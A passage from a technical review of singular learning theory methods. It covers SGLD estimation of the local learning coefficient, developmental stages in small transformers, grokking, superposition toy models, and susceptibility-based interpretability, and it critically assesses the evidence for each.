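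Preconditioning reduces the conflict between steep and flat directions by multiplying the gradient step and the noise variance by a separate factor for each weight. The sampler can then move quickly in directions where the loss is flat and slowly where it is steep. Urdshals and colleagues use a version that sets these factors from the size of recent gradients. With fixed factors, preconditioning changes how fast the sampler reaches its distribution but not the distribution itself. In the bowl example, the chain could be shorter, but the estimate at s = 10 would still be 1.00.

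### Tests on deep linear networks

The best tests of learning coefficient estimators use deep linear networks, which only multiply matrices. Such a network computes the same function as a single matrix, but many sets of weights give the same product, so its loss is highly degenerate. A theorem Miki Aoyagi published in 2024 gives the exact learning coefficient from the layer widths and the rank of the product.

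Lau and colleagues generated random networks of six sizes, from about 1,000 to 100 million weights. They reduced the rank of roughly half the matrices, generated data from each network, and ran the estimator with settings tuned once for each size. They report between 54 and 100 networks per size. The 54 largest networks had up to 40 layers, with widths between 500 and 3,000, and needed chains of 50,000 steps, of which only the last 10% counted. The estimates followed the theoretical values closely at every size, both at the weights that generated the data and at weights found by SGD. They plot the relative errors but don't state an average or maximum. Some chains diverged and gave no estimate.

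Furman and Lau (2024), in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, present the same tests and add one that follows a network through training. The loss fell in steps, as in the exact solution by Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, and the estimated LLC rose with each drop. Since the LLC is not properly defined on the plateaus between steps, they replaced the training targets with the network's current outputs, which makes the current weights a global minimum.

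These results are good evidence that SGLD can work in a space of 100 million dimensions, but weaker evidence about language models. The linear networks had matrices of exactly reduced rank and data that the network could reproduce perfectly, so their singularities were exact, while a trained transformer may have only approximate ones. Also, Aoyagi's theorem gives the global learning coefficient, the smallest LLC among all the best solutions, whereas the estimates came from one randomly chosen solution. Lau and colleagues expect the difference to be small but do not know whether it is.

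For nonlinear networks, Lau and colleagues could check only parts of the method. On a small ReLU network with two hidden layers of 20 neurons, SGLD and MALA gave nearly the same estimates for datasets of 100 to 100,000 items, and SGLD was much faster. This supports the use of small batches, but it does not show that either estimate equals the true LLC, because both are computed with the same formula. In another test, they rescaled two adjacent layers of a ReLU network by factors spanning eight orders of magnitude, which leaves the network's function and true LLC unchanged. The estimate stayed constant to within sampling error, but only with preconditioning factors set by hand from the known rescaling. Furman and Lau say that confirming the estimator's accuracy on nonlinear networks will require new mathematics.

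### Exact values and bounds for nonlinear networks

Some of that mathematics now exists for small networks. Aoyagi has derived the learning coefficient for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, and Cullen and colleagues' formula for modular addition covers neurons that square their input. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Kurumadani, 2026) gives upper bounds for networks with one hidden layer and a much wider range of smooth neurons, including those with the swish activation, x/(1 + e^(−x)).

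For example, take a network with one input, one output and ten swish neurons, trained on data that are only noise around zero. Kurumadani's bound at the solution where all 20 weights are zero uses the orders of the terms in the Taylor series of the neuron's response, which for swish are 1, 2, 4, 6 and so on. The bound on 2λ is the number of terms, counted from the lowest order up, whose orders add up to 10, the number of weights going into the neurons. The first three orders add up to 7, and the remaining 3 is half of the next order, 6, so the last term counts as half. This gives a bound of 3.5 on 2λ, so λ is at most 1.75, compared with 10 for a regular model with 20 weights.

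The rule matches earlier exact results for a single input but can be too high for more inputs, as Kurumadani shows for some linear networks. Comparing an estimate with an upper bound can detect an overestimate but not an underestimate, which short chains and large values of γ tend to produce.

An exact value for part of an attention layer comes from Varadarajan, More and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetries and Singularities*. An attention head computes its scores from the product of two matrices, the query matrix A and the transpose of the key matrix B, each with d rows and k columns. For any invertible k × k matrix ξ, replacing A with Aξ and B with B(ξ⁻¹)ᵀ leaves the product unchanged. That makes k² of the 2dk directions completely flat. If the data come from a teacher network whose product has the full rank k, then

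λ = (2dk − k²)/2.

For d = 512 and k = 64, this is 30,720, 6% below the 32,768 of a regular model with as many weights. Much larger reductions have to come from the particular solution. For instance, if the teacher's product has rank below k, the loss has additional degenerate directions, and the curvature no longer determines λ.

Varadarajan and colleagues study attention on graphs and hold everything fixed except A and B. They also assume that any change to the product alters the attention probabilities, which they say has to be verified for the data and the encoder. The formula could be used to test the estimator on attention, but a real transformer trains many heads and layers at once. Urdshals and colleagues wrote in October 2025 that the true LLC of large transformers is unknown, and the two results from 2026 are far from determining it. Urdshals and colleagues checked their own estimates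 indirectly, finding that models with higher estimates tend to tolerate less rounding of their weights.

### Checkpoints and comparisons

The theory defines the LLC at a local minimum of the population loss. A checkpoint, which is a saved copy of the weights at one point in training, is usually not at a minimum because the loss is still falling. The sampler can then drift to weights with a lower loss than the checkpoint. If it settles around a minimum that is 0.001 nats lower, the estimate falls by nβ × 0.001. With nβ at 72,000, that is a drop of 72, enough to make a small estimate negative, which is impossible for a true learning coefficient.

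A larger γ or a shorter chain prevents the drift, but either one also hides flat directions. Lau and colleagues recommend keeping γ between 1 and 10, reducing the step size gradually and lengthening the chain to match, but they used γ = 100 for both the transformer and the digit network. A positive estimate may also be wrong, because a small drift can lower it without making it negative.

Lau and colleagues therefore put more weight on comparisons than on absolute values. They trained ResNet18, an image network, on CIFAR-10 with various learning rates, batch sizes and momentum values (momentum is the share of the previous step carried over into the next). They tuned the SGLD settings once for each set of experiments and then kept them fixed. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all gave lower estimates and higher test accuracy, although most runs reached a training loss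 near zero. They repeated each experiment with five random seeds and removed the few estimates that were negative or diverged. The test images came from the same distribution as the training images, so these results are evidence only about population loss.

Keeping the settings fixed removes one source of error, but some comparisons can still be unreliable. Suppose one checkpoint has two directions with curvature 100 and another has three with curvature 0.1, while all other directions are exactly flat. Their true LLCs are 1 and 1.5. At s = 1 the estimates are 0.99 and 0.14, which puts them in the wrong order. At s = 1,000 they are 1.00 and 1.49. An estimate can also rise during training because a direction has become steeper, without any loss of degeneracy. At s = 10, a direction whose curvature grows from 0.01 to 1 adds 0.41 to the estimate and nothing to the true LLC. Measuring over a wide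 range of s would reveal both problems if the chains are long enough at each setting.

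## Stages of training and changes in the learning coefficient

With the sampler's settings fixed, a researcher can estimate the LLC at hundreds of checkpoints from one training run and plot it against time. Hoogland and colleagues did this for two small transformers. The curves rise, level off and sometimes fall, and most of these changes coincide with changes in what the networks can do.

### Two transformers and a rule for dividing their training

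The first network is a language model with about 3 million weights. It has two layers of eight attention heads each and no feedforward layers, like the models in which Olsson and colleagues found induction heads.

The second transformer has 51,717 weights and performs in-context linear regression. Each training sequence is a regression problem with its own hidden rule, a vector t of four random numbers. The sequence contains eight examples, each with a random input x, also four numbers, and an output y, the dot product of t and x plus some noise. The transformer predicts each y from its x and the examples before it. Because t is new in every sequence, the network cannot memorise it and has to work it out from the context. Statisticians know the best possible predictions for this problem, so the network's predictions can be compared with them.

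Both networks trained on each sequence only once, so the number of training steps is proportional to the number of data items n. This makes the comparison with Bayesian learning more natural than it would be if the networks had made many passes over a fixed dataset.

In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) reported sudden transitions in small autoencoders. Hoogland and colleagues expected larger networks to change more gradually, with brief pauses between changes, so they treat a plateau in the LLC curve as the boundary between two stages. To find the plateaus, they fit a smooth curve to the estimates and compute its slope against the logarithm of training time. They place a boundary where the slope is zero, or where it comes closest to zero and is below a chosen threshold.

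The division into stages depends on the checkpoint spacing, the amount of smoothing and the threshold. In each network, the curve switches between rising and falling at two of the four boundaries, which most reasonable settings should find. At the other two, the curve flattens and then continues in the same direction, so the threshold matters more.

### What the networks learned in each stage

The table gives the changes over each training stage for the language model (LM) and the regression model (LR). The language model's loss is in nats per token, and the regression model's is a mean squared error.

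| Stage | Training steps | Change in test loss | Change in LLC | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | bigram statistics |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | positions, common n-grams |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 | previous-token heads |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 | induction heads |
| LM5 | 17,000–50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 | nothing identified |
| LR1 | 0–1,000 | −0.32 | +21.4 | best prediction without context |
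| LR2 | 1,000–40,000 | −2.21 | +149 | learning from the examples |
| LR3 | 40,000–126,000 | −0.07 | −12.3 | many weights shrink to zero |
| LR4 | 126,000–320,000 | −0.05 | −44.1 | more weights shrink to zero |
| LR5 | 320,000–500,000 | −0.029 | +3.56 | nothing identified |

Bigram statistics measure how often each token follows every other token. The language model's predictions came closest to them around the end of LM1, when its score was 0.3 nats worse than a perfect bigram predictor's. In LM2 it began to use the positions of tokens. Setting the position information to zero barely changed the loss before this stage but raised it afterwards. The model also got better at completing common n-grams, which are sequences of n tokens, such as "Linux", which its tokenizer splits into three tokens, and "framework", which it splits into four.

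The induction mechanism formed over stages LM3 and LM4. Two first-layer heads began attending to the previous token, and then two second-layer heads became induction heads. As the induction heads formed, the loss at the 500th token of a text fell relative to the loss at the 50th. For example, the model became better at predicting the tokens in "Dursley" when the name had appeared earlier in the text.

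The induction mechanism began to form before LM3. During LM2, the heads that later became induction heads started to read from the part of the vector that first-layer heads write to, although neither the attention patterns nor the predictions had changed measurably. So a plateau in the LLC does not show when the mechanism that appears after it began to form.

Hoogland and colleagues trained each network with five random seeds. The first four language stages and all five regression stages appeared in every run, while LM5 split further in three of the five language runs. These repeats cover the loss and LLC curves, but the table matches stages to abilities based on one run of each network.

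### Testing the free energy formula

In seven of the ten stages, the loss fell and the LLC rose, which matches the trade-off in the free energy formula. This is weak evidence for the theory, because many theories would probably predict the same pattern for a network that starts from random weights and learns more and more structure. The sizes and timing of the changes are a harder test.

The induction heads formed in LM4, during which the loss fell by 0.40 nats per token. Each training sequence has 1,024 tokens, so each favours the later solution by about 409 nats. By the start of LM4, the network had trained on 850,000 sequences, for a total of about 350 million nats. A Bayesian learner would be undecided at that point only if λ log n were larger for the later solution by the same amount. Since log n is about 13.7, the two learning coefficients would have to differ by about 25 million. But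 λ cannot exceed half the number of weights, or about 1.7 million here. So the two main terms of the formula cannot explain the timing of LM4, whatever the true coefficients are. The neglected terms would have to contribute about 100 nats for every weight in the network.

A more likely explanation is that gradient descent needed thousands of steps to build heads that work together. Hoogland and colleagues claim only a qualitative resemblance to Bayesian learning, so this calculation doesn't contradict them. But it does mean the stages they found aren't evidence that the formula determines when a transformer acquires an ability.

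The size of an estimated change may also differ from the change in the true λ. For the language model, Hoogland and colleagues set nβ to 21.7 and γ to 100, so the ratio s is about 0.2. At that ratio, a direction in the bowl example would need a curvature of about 5 to contribute even half of what it should. The rise of 26.4 in LM1 may therefore come partly from directions becoming steeper, which would not change the true λ.

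### Stages in which the learning coefficient fell

In LR1, the regression model learned to predict zero for every y, which is the best prediction without context because the average rule is zero. In LR2, it learned to use the examples, and the LLC rose by 149. The LLC fell by 12.3 in LR3 and by 44.1 in LR4, while the test loss continued to fall slightly.

The simple trade-off does not predict a move from one solution to a later one with both a lower loss and a lower λ. Both main terms of the formula favour the later solution at every n, so a Bayesian learner would never have preferred the earlier one.

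Errors in the estimates probably don't explain the falls either. Hoogland and colleagues report that repeated estimates for this network have a standard deviation of 4.2 on average, so both falls are much larger than the noise, unlike the rise of 3.56 in LR5. Drift of the sampler towards lower losses would also be too small to explain them, since the loss fell by only 0.15 in total after LR2. With nβ at 66.7, drifting that far would lower an estimate by only 10. This error would also be largest at the start of LR3, so it would make the later fall look smaller.

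The evidence for the dip of 1.57 in the language model's learning coefficient is weaker. The loss fell by another 0.74 nats after LM3, so the sampler could have found weights with a lower loss than the checkpoint's. A difference of only 0.07 nats would be enough to produce a dip of this size. All five runs have a similar third stage, but that doesn't rule out a systematic error, which would appear in every run.

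Hoogland and colleagues suggest that the regression model became simpler because some of its parts stopped mattering. Transformers contain layer normalisation steps, which rescale the vector at each position and multiply each coordinate by a trained weight. In the last of these steps, many weights shrank to zero during LR3 and LR4, so the model's prediction came to depend on only a handful of coordinates. The later weights that act on the other coordinates then had little effect. Some attention heads also developed a fixed attention pattern that doesn't depend on the input.

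To see how this can lower λ, suppose one matrix feeds into another that has 64 outputs. If the first matrix loses one dimension, 64 weights in the second no longer affect the result, and λ falls by 32. This requires the lost dimension to be exactly zero, but the collapse in the trained network was only partial. In the matrix that encodes the inputs, for example, the weakest of five dimensions still accounted for 2.9% of the variance, compared with about 24% for each of the others. The estimate of λ can still fall without exact zeros, because nearly flat directions add little to the sampler's estimate.

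The shrinking happened without weight decay or any other explicit penalty on complexity. It may reflect a bias of noisy gradient descent toward degenerate solutions, like the one Larsson describes. Hoogland and colleagues note that a lower LLC at equal loss reduces the free energy, but that an ideal Bayesian learner would never have been at the less degenerate solution. They consider these stages an open problem for theories of how networks develop, and they have not shown that either the change in degeneracy or the change in structure causes the other.

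During LR3 and LR4, the LLC and the test loss on typical problems both fell, but the network got worse at problems whose inputs x were much larger than usual. It kept improving on problems with unusually large rules t.

Hoogland and colleagues also compared the LLC with the trace and largest eigenvalue of the Hessian for this network. These two measures of curvature revealed only one of the four boundaries, and from about step 20,000 they fell while the LLC was still rising. The LLC estimate therefore doesn't simply track the usual curvature measures. But this doesn't show that it measures exact degeneracy. The steepest directions dominate the trace, while each direction can add at most 1/2 to the LLC estimate, so changes in moderately steep directions could shift the estimate and barely affect the trace.

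### From a general solution to a memorised one

Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, studied a transition that fits the trade-off better. They trained a two-layer transformer with 2.65 million weights on longer regression problems, drawing the hidden rules from a fixed list of M rules. A network can succeed at this task by memorising the list and using the examples to decide which rule applies, or by ignoring the list and fitting a rule to the examples with ridge regression, a standard method that keeps the fitted coefficients small.

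For instance, suppose each rule is a single slope and the list contains only the slopes 1 and 3. A new problem has a slope of 1.8, and its first example is x = 1, y = 1.8. With the noise level that Carroll and colleagues use, the memorising method estimates a slope of 1.08, while ridge regression estimates 1.60. As more examples arrive, the ridge estimate approaches 1.8 and the memorising method's estimate approaches 1. On problems from the list, however, the memorising method has the lowest possible average loss for every finite M, though its advantage shrinks as M grows.

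Carroll and colleagues trained networks on lists of 1 to 32,768 rules, and one network with a new rule for every sequence. The fully trained networks behaved like the memorising method with 128 rules or fewer, and like ridge regression with 362 or more. With between 16 and 128 rules, the network first approached ridge regression and then moved away from it. Its loss on new rules fell, then rose as it specialised in the rules on the list. Panwar and colleagues had seen the same pattern earlier and suggested that networks are biased towards simple solutions.

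A bias towards simplicity would explain why ridge regression appears, but not why it later disappears. Carroll and colleagues argue that the balance between accuracy and simplicity changes during training. Ridge regression has the higher loss and, they suppose, the lower LLC, so the free energy formula would favour it only while n is small. With very few rules, memorising should be both simpler and more accurate, so the network should memorise without learning ridge regression first.

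To check this, they estimated the LLC of the fully trained networks. For networks that memorised, the LLC rose with M and passed the value for ridge regression at about the number of rules where the temporary ridge phase begins. The explanation requires this order, and the estimates could easily have contradicted it. But the LLC unexpectedly stopped rising above M = 32. The value for ridge regression also comes from networks that still used it at the end of training on many rules, and networks that used it only temporarily may have had a different LLC at that stage.

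The formula implies that every network should eventually leave ridge regression, since memorising always has a slightly lower loss. But networks with 362 or more rules never left it during training. Carroll and colleagues could not determine why. The possible causes they mention include limited capacity, too little training, and a real difference between gradient descent and Bayesian learning.

In these experiments, the solution that was more accurate on the training distribution did worse on shifted data (problems with new rules).

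### Grokking

In grokking, a network changes from memorising its training data to using a general method. It reaches nearly perfect training accuracy early, does poorly on held-out data for a long time, and then suddenly improves on it. Power and colleagues described this in 2022 in transformers that learn modular arithmetic. Carroll and colleagues point out that their trade-off between loss and complexity does not cover grokking, because complexity falls while the training loss stays about the same. They suggest that the lower-order terms of the formula might account for it.

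Cullen and colleagues measured the LLC during grokking in their two-layer network with squaring neurons. They trained the network with 100 random seeds to add numbers modulo 53, using 40% of the 2,809 possible pairs. Training accuracy rose almost at once. The LLC climbed to a peak, then declined as accuracy on held-out pairs rose sharply. They estimated the LLC from the training pairs alone, so the decline reflects a change in the weights that barely shows in the training loss or training accuracy. The pattern also appeared with other moduli, network widths, learning rates and amounts of weight decay. Higher learning rates shortened the delay before held-out accuracy rose and lowered the LLC's peak.

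Like the LLC, the trace of the Hessian peaked before the network generalised, then fell. The two diverged only after accuracy on the held-out pairs had levelled off, when the trace rose and the LLC kept falling. In this experiment, the LLC was therefore little better than an ordinary curvature measure as a signal that generalisation was coming.

Cullen and colleagues interpret the decline as a move from a memorising solution with a high LLC to a generalising one with a lower LLC. The evidence for this ranking is the measured curve, since their exact formulas do not support it. With 1,024 neurons and a modulus of 53, the formula for the memorising solution gives a λ of at most 27,136, while the one for a generic generalising solution gives 80,896. These values are not really comparable, because the first formula holds the weights going into the neurons fixed and the second counts all the weights.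 A generalising solution that effectively used only a third of the neurons would also have a λ below 27,136. But the final LLC grew in proportion to network width in their experiments, so wider networks do not seem to settle on one small solution and leave the other neurons unused.

Panickssery and Vaintrob had earlier estimated the LLC in networks that learned modular addition. Cullen and colleagues say that their curves also followed the held-out loss. In networks that generalised, the estimate grew in proportion to the modulus, and Cullen and colleagues reproduced this result.

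None of this predicts how long grokking takes. Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, tried to predict the delay from the change in free energy, by analogy with chemistry, where the logarithm of a reaction's waiting time depends on an energy. He trained 500 networks on addition modulo 53, and 168 grokked. He interpreted the results from those 168 as showing that larger drops in free energy went with longer delays, but the fit was poor. The direction of the relationship is also uncertain, because his printed definition of the change in free energy has the opposite sign from his description.

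A deeper problem with the analogy is that the waiting time in chemistry depends on the height of the barrier between two states, which their difference in energy does not determine. Lakkapragada recognises that a direct test needs a way to measure the barrier, which he leaves to future work.

He also estimated the LLC of polynomials fitted to 500 data points. With fewer coefficients than data points, the model is regular and the true λ is half the number of coefficients, but his estimates were lower. The estimator probably missed directions in which the loss is almost flat. On inputs between −0.5 and 0.5, for example, x²⁰ is never larger than about 0.000001, so changing its coefficient barely affects the loss. His estimates were lower for narrower input ranges, as this explanation predicts. He suggests that different polynomials may agree on the limited range of inputs he used, but that cannot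 be the reason, because two polynomials that agree on a whole interval are identical.

Lakkapragada also mentions that, on a sine-wave problem, a wide network that memorised the data had a lower LLC than a compact model that generalised. The two had different architectures, so this doesn't contradict the curves from a single network, but it suggests that the LLC cannot rank unrelated models by how well they generalise.

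### Toy models of superposition and the missing control

Chen and colleagues found transitions in a toy model from *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022). In this model, a small network is trained to compress a list of features into fewer numbers and then reconstruct the list. If it compresses the list to two numbers, it can store two features perfectly by giving each its own axis. If most features are absent from any given input, it can reconstruct the list more accurately by storing more than two, even though they interfere with each other somewhat. Researchers call this superposition. The trained networks arrange the features in regular patterns, such as at the corners of a polygon, and Elhage and colleagues observed that learning proceeds in surprisingly distinct steps.

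Chen and colleagues found their transitions in networks with two hidden dimensions and very sparse features. Lakkapragada tested his waiting-time idea on 60 toy models of superposition, but the results were inconclusive. The direction of the relationship reversed when he changed the method for detecting a transition in the loss curve. Stage boundaries in a transformer could also depend on the detection method, although Hoogland and colleagues at least fix their rule for identifying stages before looking for abilities that match them.

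In a 2026 forum post, a researcher described a more critical replication, in which the toy model was trained with 20 seeds at the same settings. Only about 25% of the runs showed a plateau followed by a sudden jump in the effective rank of the weights, from about 1.81 to 2. In those runs, the LLC was higher at the jump than at randomly chosen points in the same run. The features had appeared much earlier, at around step 700, without a comparable signal in the LLC.

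The researcher then made the features less sparse, so that the network stored exactly two of them and no transition occurred, but the LLC drifted about three times as much as in the setting with transitions. If the LLC can change this much when no new structure forms, a change in the LLC is not enough to show that structure has formed. Part of the difference may come from curvature. If sparsity is the probability that a feature is absent, lowering it from 0.7 to 0.3 makes each feature appear more than twice as often. Errors in storing the feature then add more to the loss, so the loss becomes steeper, which alone can raise the LLC estimate.

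This is one author's post about a network far simpler than a transformer, so it does not refute the results of Hoogland and colleagues. Their evidence on consistency across seeds is better. If only a quarter of language-model runs had the first four stages, the chance of finding those stages in all five runs would be about one in a thousand. Their transformers clearly develop more consistently than the post's toy models, at least in their LLC curves.

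The objection about sparsity is harder to answer, because Hoogland and colleagues did not run a matched experiment in which a transformer trains without forming new structure. Their closest comparison is a one-layer language model, which cannot form the two-layer induction mechanism. Its LLC also dipped, between steps 400 and 900, and they did not investigate why. The dip in LM3 may therefore be unrelated to the previous-token heads that formed at the same time. A direct control would be to train the same two-layer model on text with repeated patterns removed. If the LLC still dipped and then rose at the usual times, the link between those changes and the induction heads would be doubtful.

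## How a model's components respond to changes in the data

If the sampler moves only the weights of a single attention head and keeps the rest of the network fixed, it gives an estimate of the learning coefficient for that head alone. This number measures how tightly the data constrain the head's weights, but not which data constrain them. To find out, researchers can change the mixture of data slightly and work out whether the weights become more or less free to move. *Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls this response a susceptibility, after the quantity in physics that measures how strongly a material magnetises in a weak magnetic field.

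### A derivative that needs no retraining

Suppose a model's data come from a distribution q, and we replace a small share h of them with data from another distribution q′, such as computer code. The population loss at weights w becomes

L^h(w) = (1 − h)·L(w) + h·L′(w),

where L′ is the average loss on q′. The local posterior, which the LLC estimator also samples, gives w a probability proportional to exp(−nβL^h(w) − (γ/2)·‖w − w\*‖²). Changing h therefore changes how the weights spread out around the trained solution w\*. Let φ(w) be any quantity that depends on the weights, and ⟨φ⟩ its average over this posterior. The susceptibility of φ is

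χ = (1/nβ) · d⟨φ⟩/dh, at h = 0.

Measuring this directly would require new samples for every q′, but there is a shortcut. Raising h by a tiny amount dh multiplies the unnormalised probability of w by 1 − nβ·(L′(w) − L(w))·dh. Weights that do badly on the new data lose probability, so ⟨φ⟩ falls if φ tends to be high at those weights. After rescaling the probabilities to add up to one, we get

χ = −Cov(φ, L′ − L),

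where the covariance is the average of the product minus the product of the averages, both under the original posterior. One set of samples therefore works for every q′, and nobody has to retrain the network.

For an attention head, Baker and colleagues define φ as the excess loss L(w) − L(w\*) when only that head's weights change. The average of φ, multiplied by nβ, is the head's estimated LLC.

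For example, suppose a head has a single weight v, and the excess loss is v² on ordinary text and 3v² on code. With nβ = 30 and no localisation, the average excess loss on ordinary text is 1/60, or about 0.017. Adding code makes the loss steeper, which keeps v closer to zero and lowers this average, so the susceptibility is negative (about −0.0011). If the excess loss on legal text is only v²/4, adding legal text lets v move further from zero and raises the average, so the susceptibility is positive (about 0.0004).

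Like any derivative, the susceptibility is reliable only for small changes. In this example, the excess loss on the mixture with code is (1 + 2h)·v², so we can compare the prediction with the exact result.

| Share of code | Predicted fall in ⟨φ⟩ | Actual fall |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 2% |
| 10% | 20% | 17% |
| 50% | 100% | 50% |

Baker and colleagues' description of the susceptibility as a kind of rate of change of the learning coefficient is only loosely true. In the example, the loss is always a multiple of v², so the true LLC is 1/2 for every mixture. The susceptibility is still nonzero, because φ continues to measure the loss on ordinary text while the posterior changes. For a loss shaped like a bowl, the susceptibility depends only on curvatures, which the Hessian would also give. For other shapes, the susceptibility and the Hessian can give different information, and *Interpretability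 for Turing Machines* (2026) works out a minimal example in which susceptibilities detect an error direction that the Hessian misses.

### Finding the induction heads again

Baker and colleagues applied the method to the two-layer language model that Hoogland and colleagues had followed through training, treating each of its 16 attention heads as a component. For q′ they used 13 subsets of the Pile, a large public collection of text. The subsets included code, legal opinions, patents, mathematics problems and company emails. The researchers mixed each subset into the ordinary data at a proportion of 10%. The choice of 10% only rescales the covariance, because the loss on a mixture changes in proportion to h. Subsets that differ more from ordinary text tend to give larger values, so the sizes are hard to compare between subsets.

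Baker and colleagues also computed a susceptibility for each token y in its context x, replacing L′ with the loss on that token alone, to see which patterns in a subset matter. Averaging these over q′ gives the susceptibility for the whole subset. For example, if the changes to a head that raise the average loss also tend to make "sat" less probable after the second "The cat", the covariance is positive and the susceptibility is negative. They describe such a head as expressing that continuation. If the same changes tend to make "sat" more probable, they describe the head as suppressing it. They apply this interpretation after subtracting each head's average susceptibility over all tokens.

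For each layer, they built a response matrix with 20,000 tokens from each dataset as rows and the layer's eight heads as columns. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the rows vary most.

| Component | Variance, first layer | Variance, second layer | Tokens it separates | Heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.34% | 99.14% | word endings, repeated sequences and closing brackets from word starts and spaces | all heads alike |
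| 2 | 1.83% | 0.39% | word endings from repeated sequences | induction circuit from the rest |
| 3 | 0.73% | 0.11% | closing brackets, less cleanly | three heads that earlier work had linked to brackets, and two others |

The second component is the main result. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues had already worked out the roles of many heads in this network in 2024, partly by disabling them. They assigned five heads to the induction circuit: two induction heads in the second layer, and three heads in the first layer that supply them with information. The second component separated exactly these five heads from the other eleven. If the division within each layer were random, a match this good would happen about once in 16,000 attempts. Baker and colleagues found the same agreement in all four training runs they examined.

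This is good evidence that the response matrix contains information about the circuit. However, the researchers already knew which heads to look for, and the component accounts for less than 2% of the variance in either layer, so someone without that knowledge could easily have ignored it.

The first component may come partly from the estimator. To compute the product of averages, Baker and colleagues move only the head's weights when averaging the excess loss, but move every weight in the network when averaging the loss on the token. Each estimate therefore includes an extra term, the head's average excess loss multiplied by how much more the token's loss rises when every weight moves than when only the head's weights move, relative to the average token. Apart from its size, this term should be similar for every head. It should be positive for tokens that the network predicts well, since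 their loss has the most room to rise. These tokens often include word endings, repeated sequences and closing brackets.

If this conjecture is right, a positive value need not mean that a head suppresses a token. The conjecture would also fit Wang and Murfet's (2026) observation in *Patterning* that the heads' raw susceptibilities to repeated sequences are all positive, even for the induction heads. In a preliminary comparison, Baker and colleagues found no simple relation between their notions of expression and suppression and neurons that directly promote or suppress particular tokens. The separation of heads is therefore better established than the meaning of the susceptibilities' signs.

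Susceptibilities barely correlated with the loss on each token, or with the change in that loss from disabling a head, which suggests they aren't just another measure of how hard a token is to predict.

### Clusters of tokens in a larger model

Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, moved to Pythia-14M, an openly released language model with 14 million weights. They sampled 780,000 tokens with their contexts from 13 subsets of the Pile and computed a list of 32 susceptibilities for each token, one per component. They expected tokens that follow their contexts for similar reasons to have similar lists.

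To make "reasons" precise, they put the true probability of each next token in each context into a matrix and use singular value decomposition to split it into independent patterns, called modes. In their toy example, one context always continues with a capitalised word, another always continues with a new line, and a third can continue either way. The decomposition gives one mode for what the continuations share and another for the contrast between them, in which the third context has zero weight.

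Apart from a constant shared by all tokens, a token's susceptibility is the sum of the network's responses to the modes, each weighted by how strongly that mode accounts for the token. Two tokens can have similar susceptibilities because the same modes account for both, or because they differ only in modes that the network doesn't respond to. Nobody knows the true probabilities for real text, so Gordon and colleagues can use the theory to explain why clusters form but not to predict which ones will.

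To find the clusters, they first subtracted each token's average across the components, which removes most of the variation that all the components share. They then linked each token to its 45 nearest neighbours and searched for groups with few links to tokens outside the group. The resulting 510 clusters reflect more than which token comes next. For example, the asterisk appears in separate clusters when it means multiplication and when it marks italics, and opening and closing quotation marks also fall into different clusters. Different tokens can also share a cluster. One cluster contains the variable names h, u, y, o and w after a multiplication sign, and another contains "will", "must", "should" and "would" after a subject.

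Claude Opus 4.5, a language model, wrote the labels for the clusters, and the researchers reviewed them. The researchers also examined 30 randomly chosen clusters in more detail and judged that in most of them, a single theme described more than 90% of the tokens. People can often find a theme in a group after seeing it, so a check against an independent method is more convincing.

For this check, Gordon and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to describe another network's activity as a combination of a few features from a long list. For 259 of the 510 clusters, they found a feature that was unusually active on at least 80% of the sampled tokens in the cluster. Most of these features were active on less than 5% of tokens from other clusters, so the matches are fairly specific. But the features came from Pythia-70M, because none were available for the smaller Pythia-14M.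 A match therefore shows that both methods picked out the same pattern in text, but not that Pythia-14M uses that feature in its computation.

They also tested whether the clusters stay together when the susceptibilities come from larger models, with up to 1.4 billion weights. The clusters stayed better separated from other tokens than random groups did. Groups matched for their tokens would have been a harder test, because many clusters contain only one kind of token, and repeated instances of a token might stay close together in any model. When they searched for new clusters in the larger models, they found only 241 to 358 per model, although larger models presumably recognise more patterns. They suggest that sampling is harder and distances are noisier in higher dimensions, and that the clusters may blur together because larger models respond to more patterns.

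### Does the posterior matter?

If the shape of the loss carries information about structure, replacing the posterior with plain noise should make the results worse. Gordon and colleagues tested this by setting nβ to zero, so that the loss had no effect on the sampler, which added Gaussian noise of equal strength to every weight. They kept the covariance formula and the tokens the same.

| | Local posterior | Plain Gaussian |
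|---|---|---|
| Clusters found | 510 | 288 |
| Variance in first component | 71% | 87% |
| Average tokens per cluster | 976 | 567 |
| Variety of tokens in a cluster (entropy) | 1.23 | 0.94 |

With plain noise, the components responded more alike, and opening and closing quotation marks no longer formed separate clusters. So the loss does affect the result. But 288 clusters remained, which means much of the structure comes from the covariance formula and the text rather than from the posterior.

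A poor sampler could also produce clusters. Every token's estimate uses the same 400 draws, so two tokens whose losses rise and fall together will get similar susceptibilities whatever distribution the draws come from. Sensible clusters are therefore weak evidence that the sampler worked. Baker and colleagues call sampling quality their main limitation. They say that how the sampler's settings affect susceptibilities is still poorly understood, and that successive draws are correlated.

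The comparison is also weak evidence about degeneracy in Watanabe's sense. Gordon and colleagues used nβ = 3 and γ = 300 for Pythia-14M, so the ratio s is 0.01. In a simple bowl, the loss would then noticeably restrain the weights only in directions with a curvature of around 100 or more. These steepest directions probably account for most of the difference between the two columns. Without the loss to restrain them, the weights may also have moved to where the loss is much higher, so the two methods may differ in how strongly they disturb the network as well as in which directions.

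### Choosing data to produce a structure

Wang and Murfet run the method backwards. Let μ be a list of the averages ⟨φ⟩ for several components, let dh be a list of small changes in the weight of each training example, and let χ be the matrix of susceptibilities. Leaving out factors of nβ,

dμ = χ·dh, and so dh = χ⁺·dμ,

where χ⁺ is the pseudoinverse of χ. It gives the smallest change in the data that produces the wanted change in μ, if any change in the data can. They call this patterning. If the wanted change lies along one principal component, the answer is simply to change the weight of the tokens that belong to that component.

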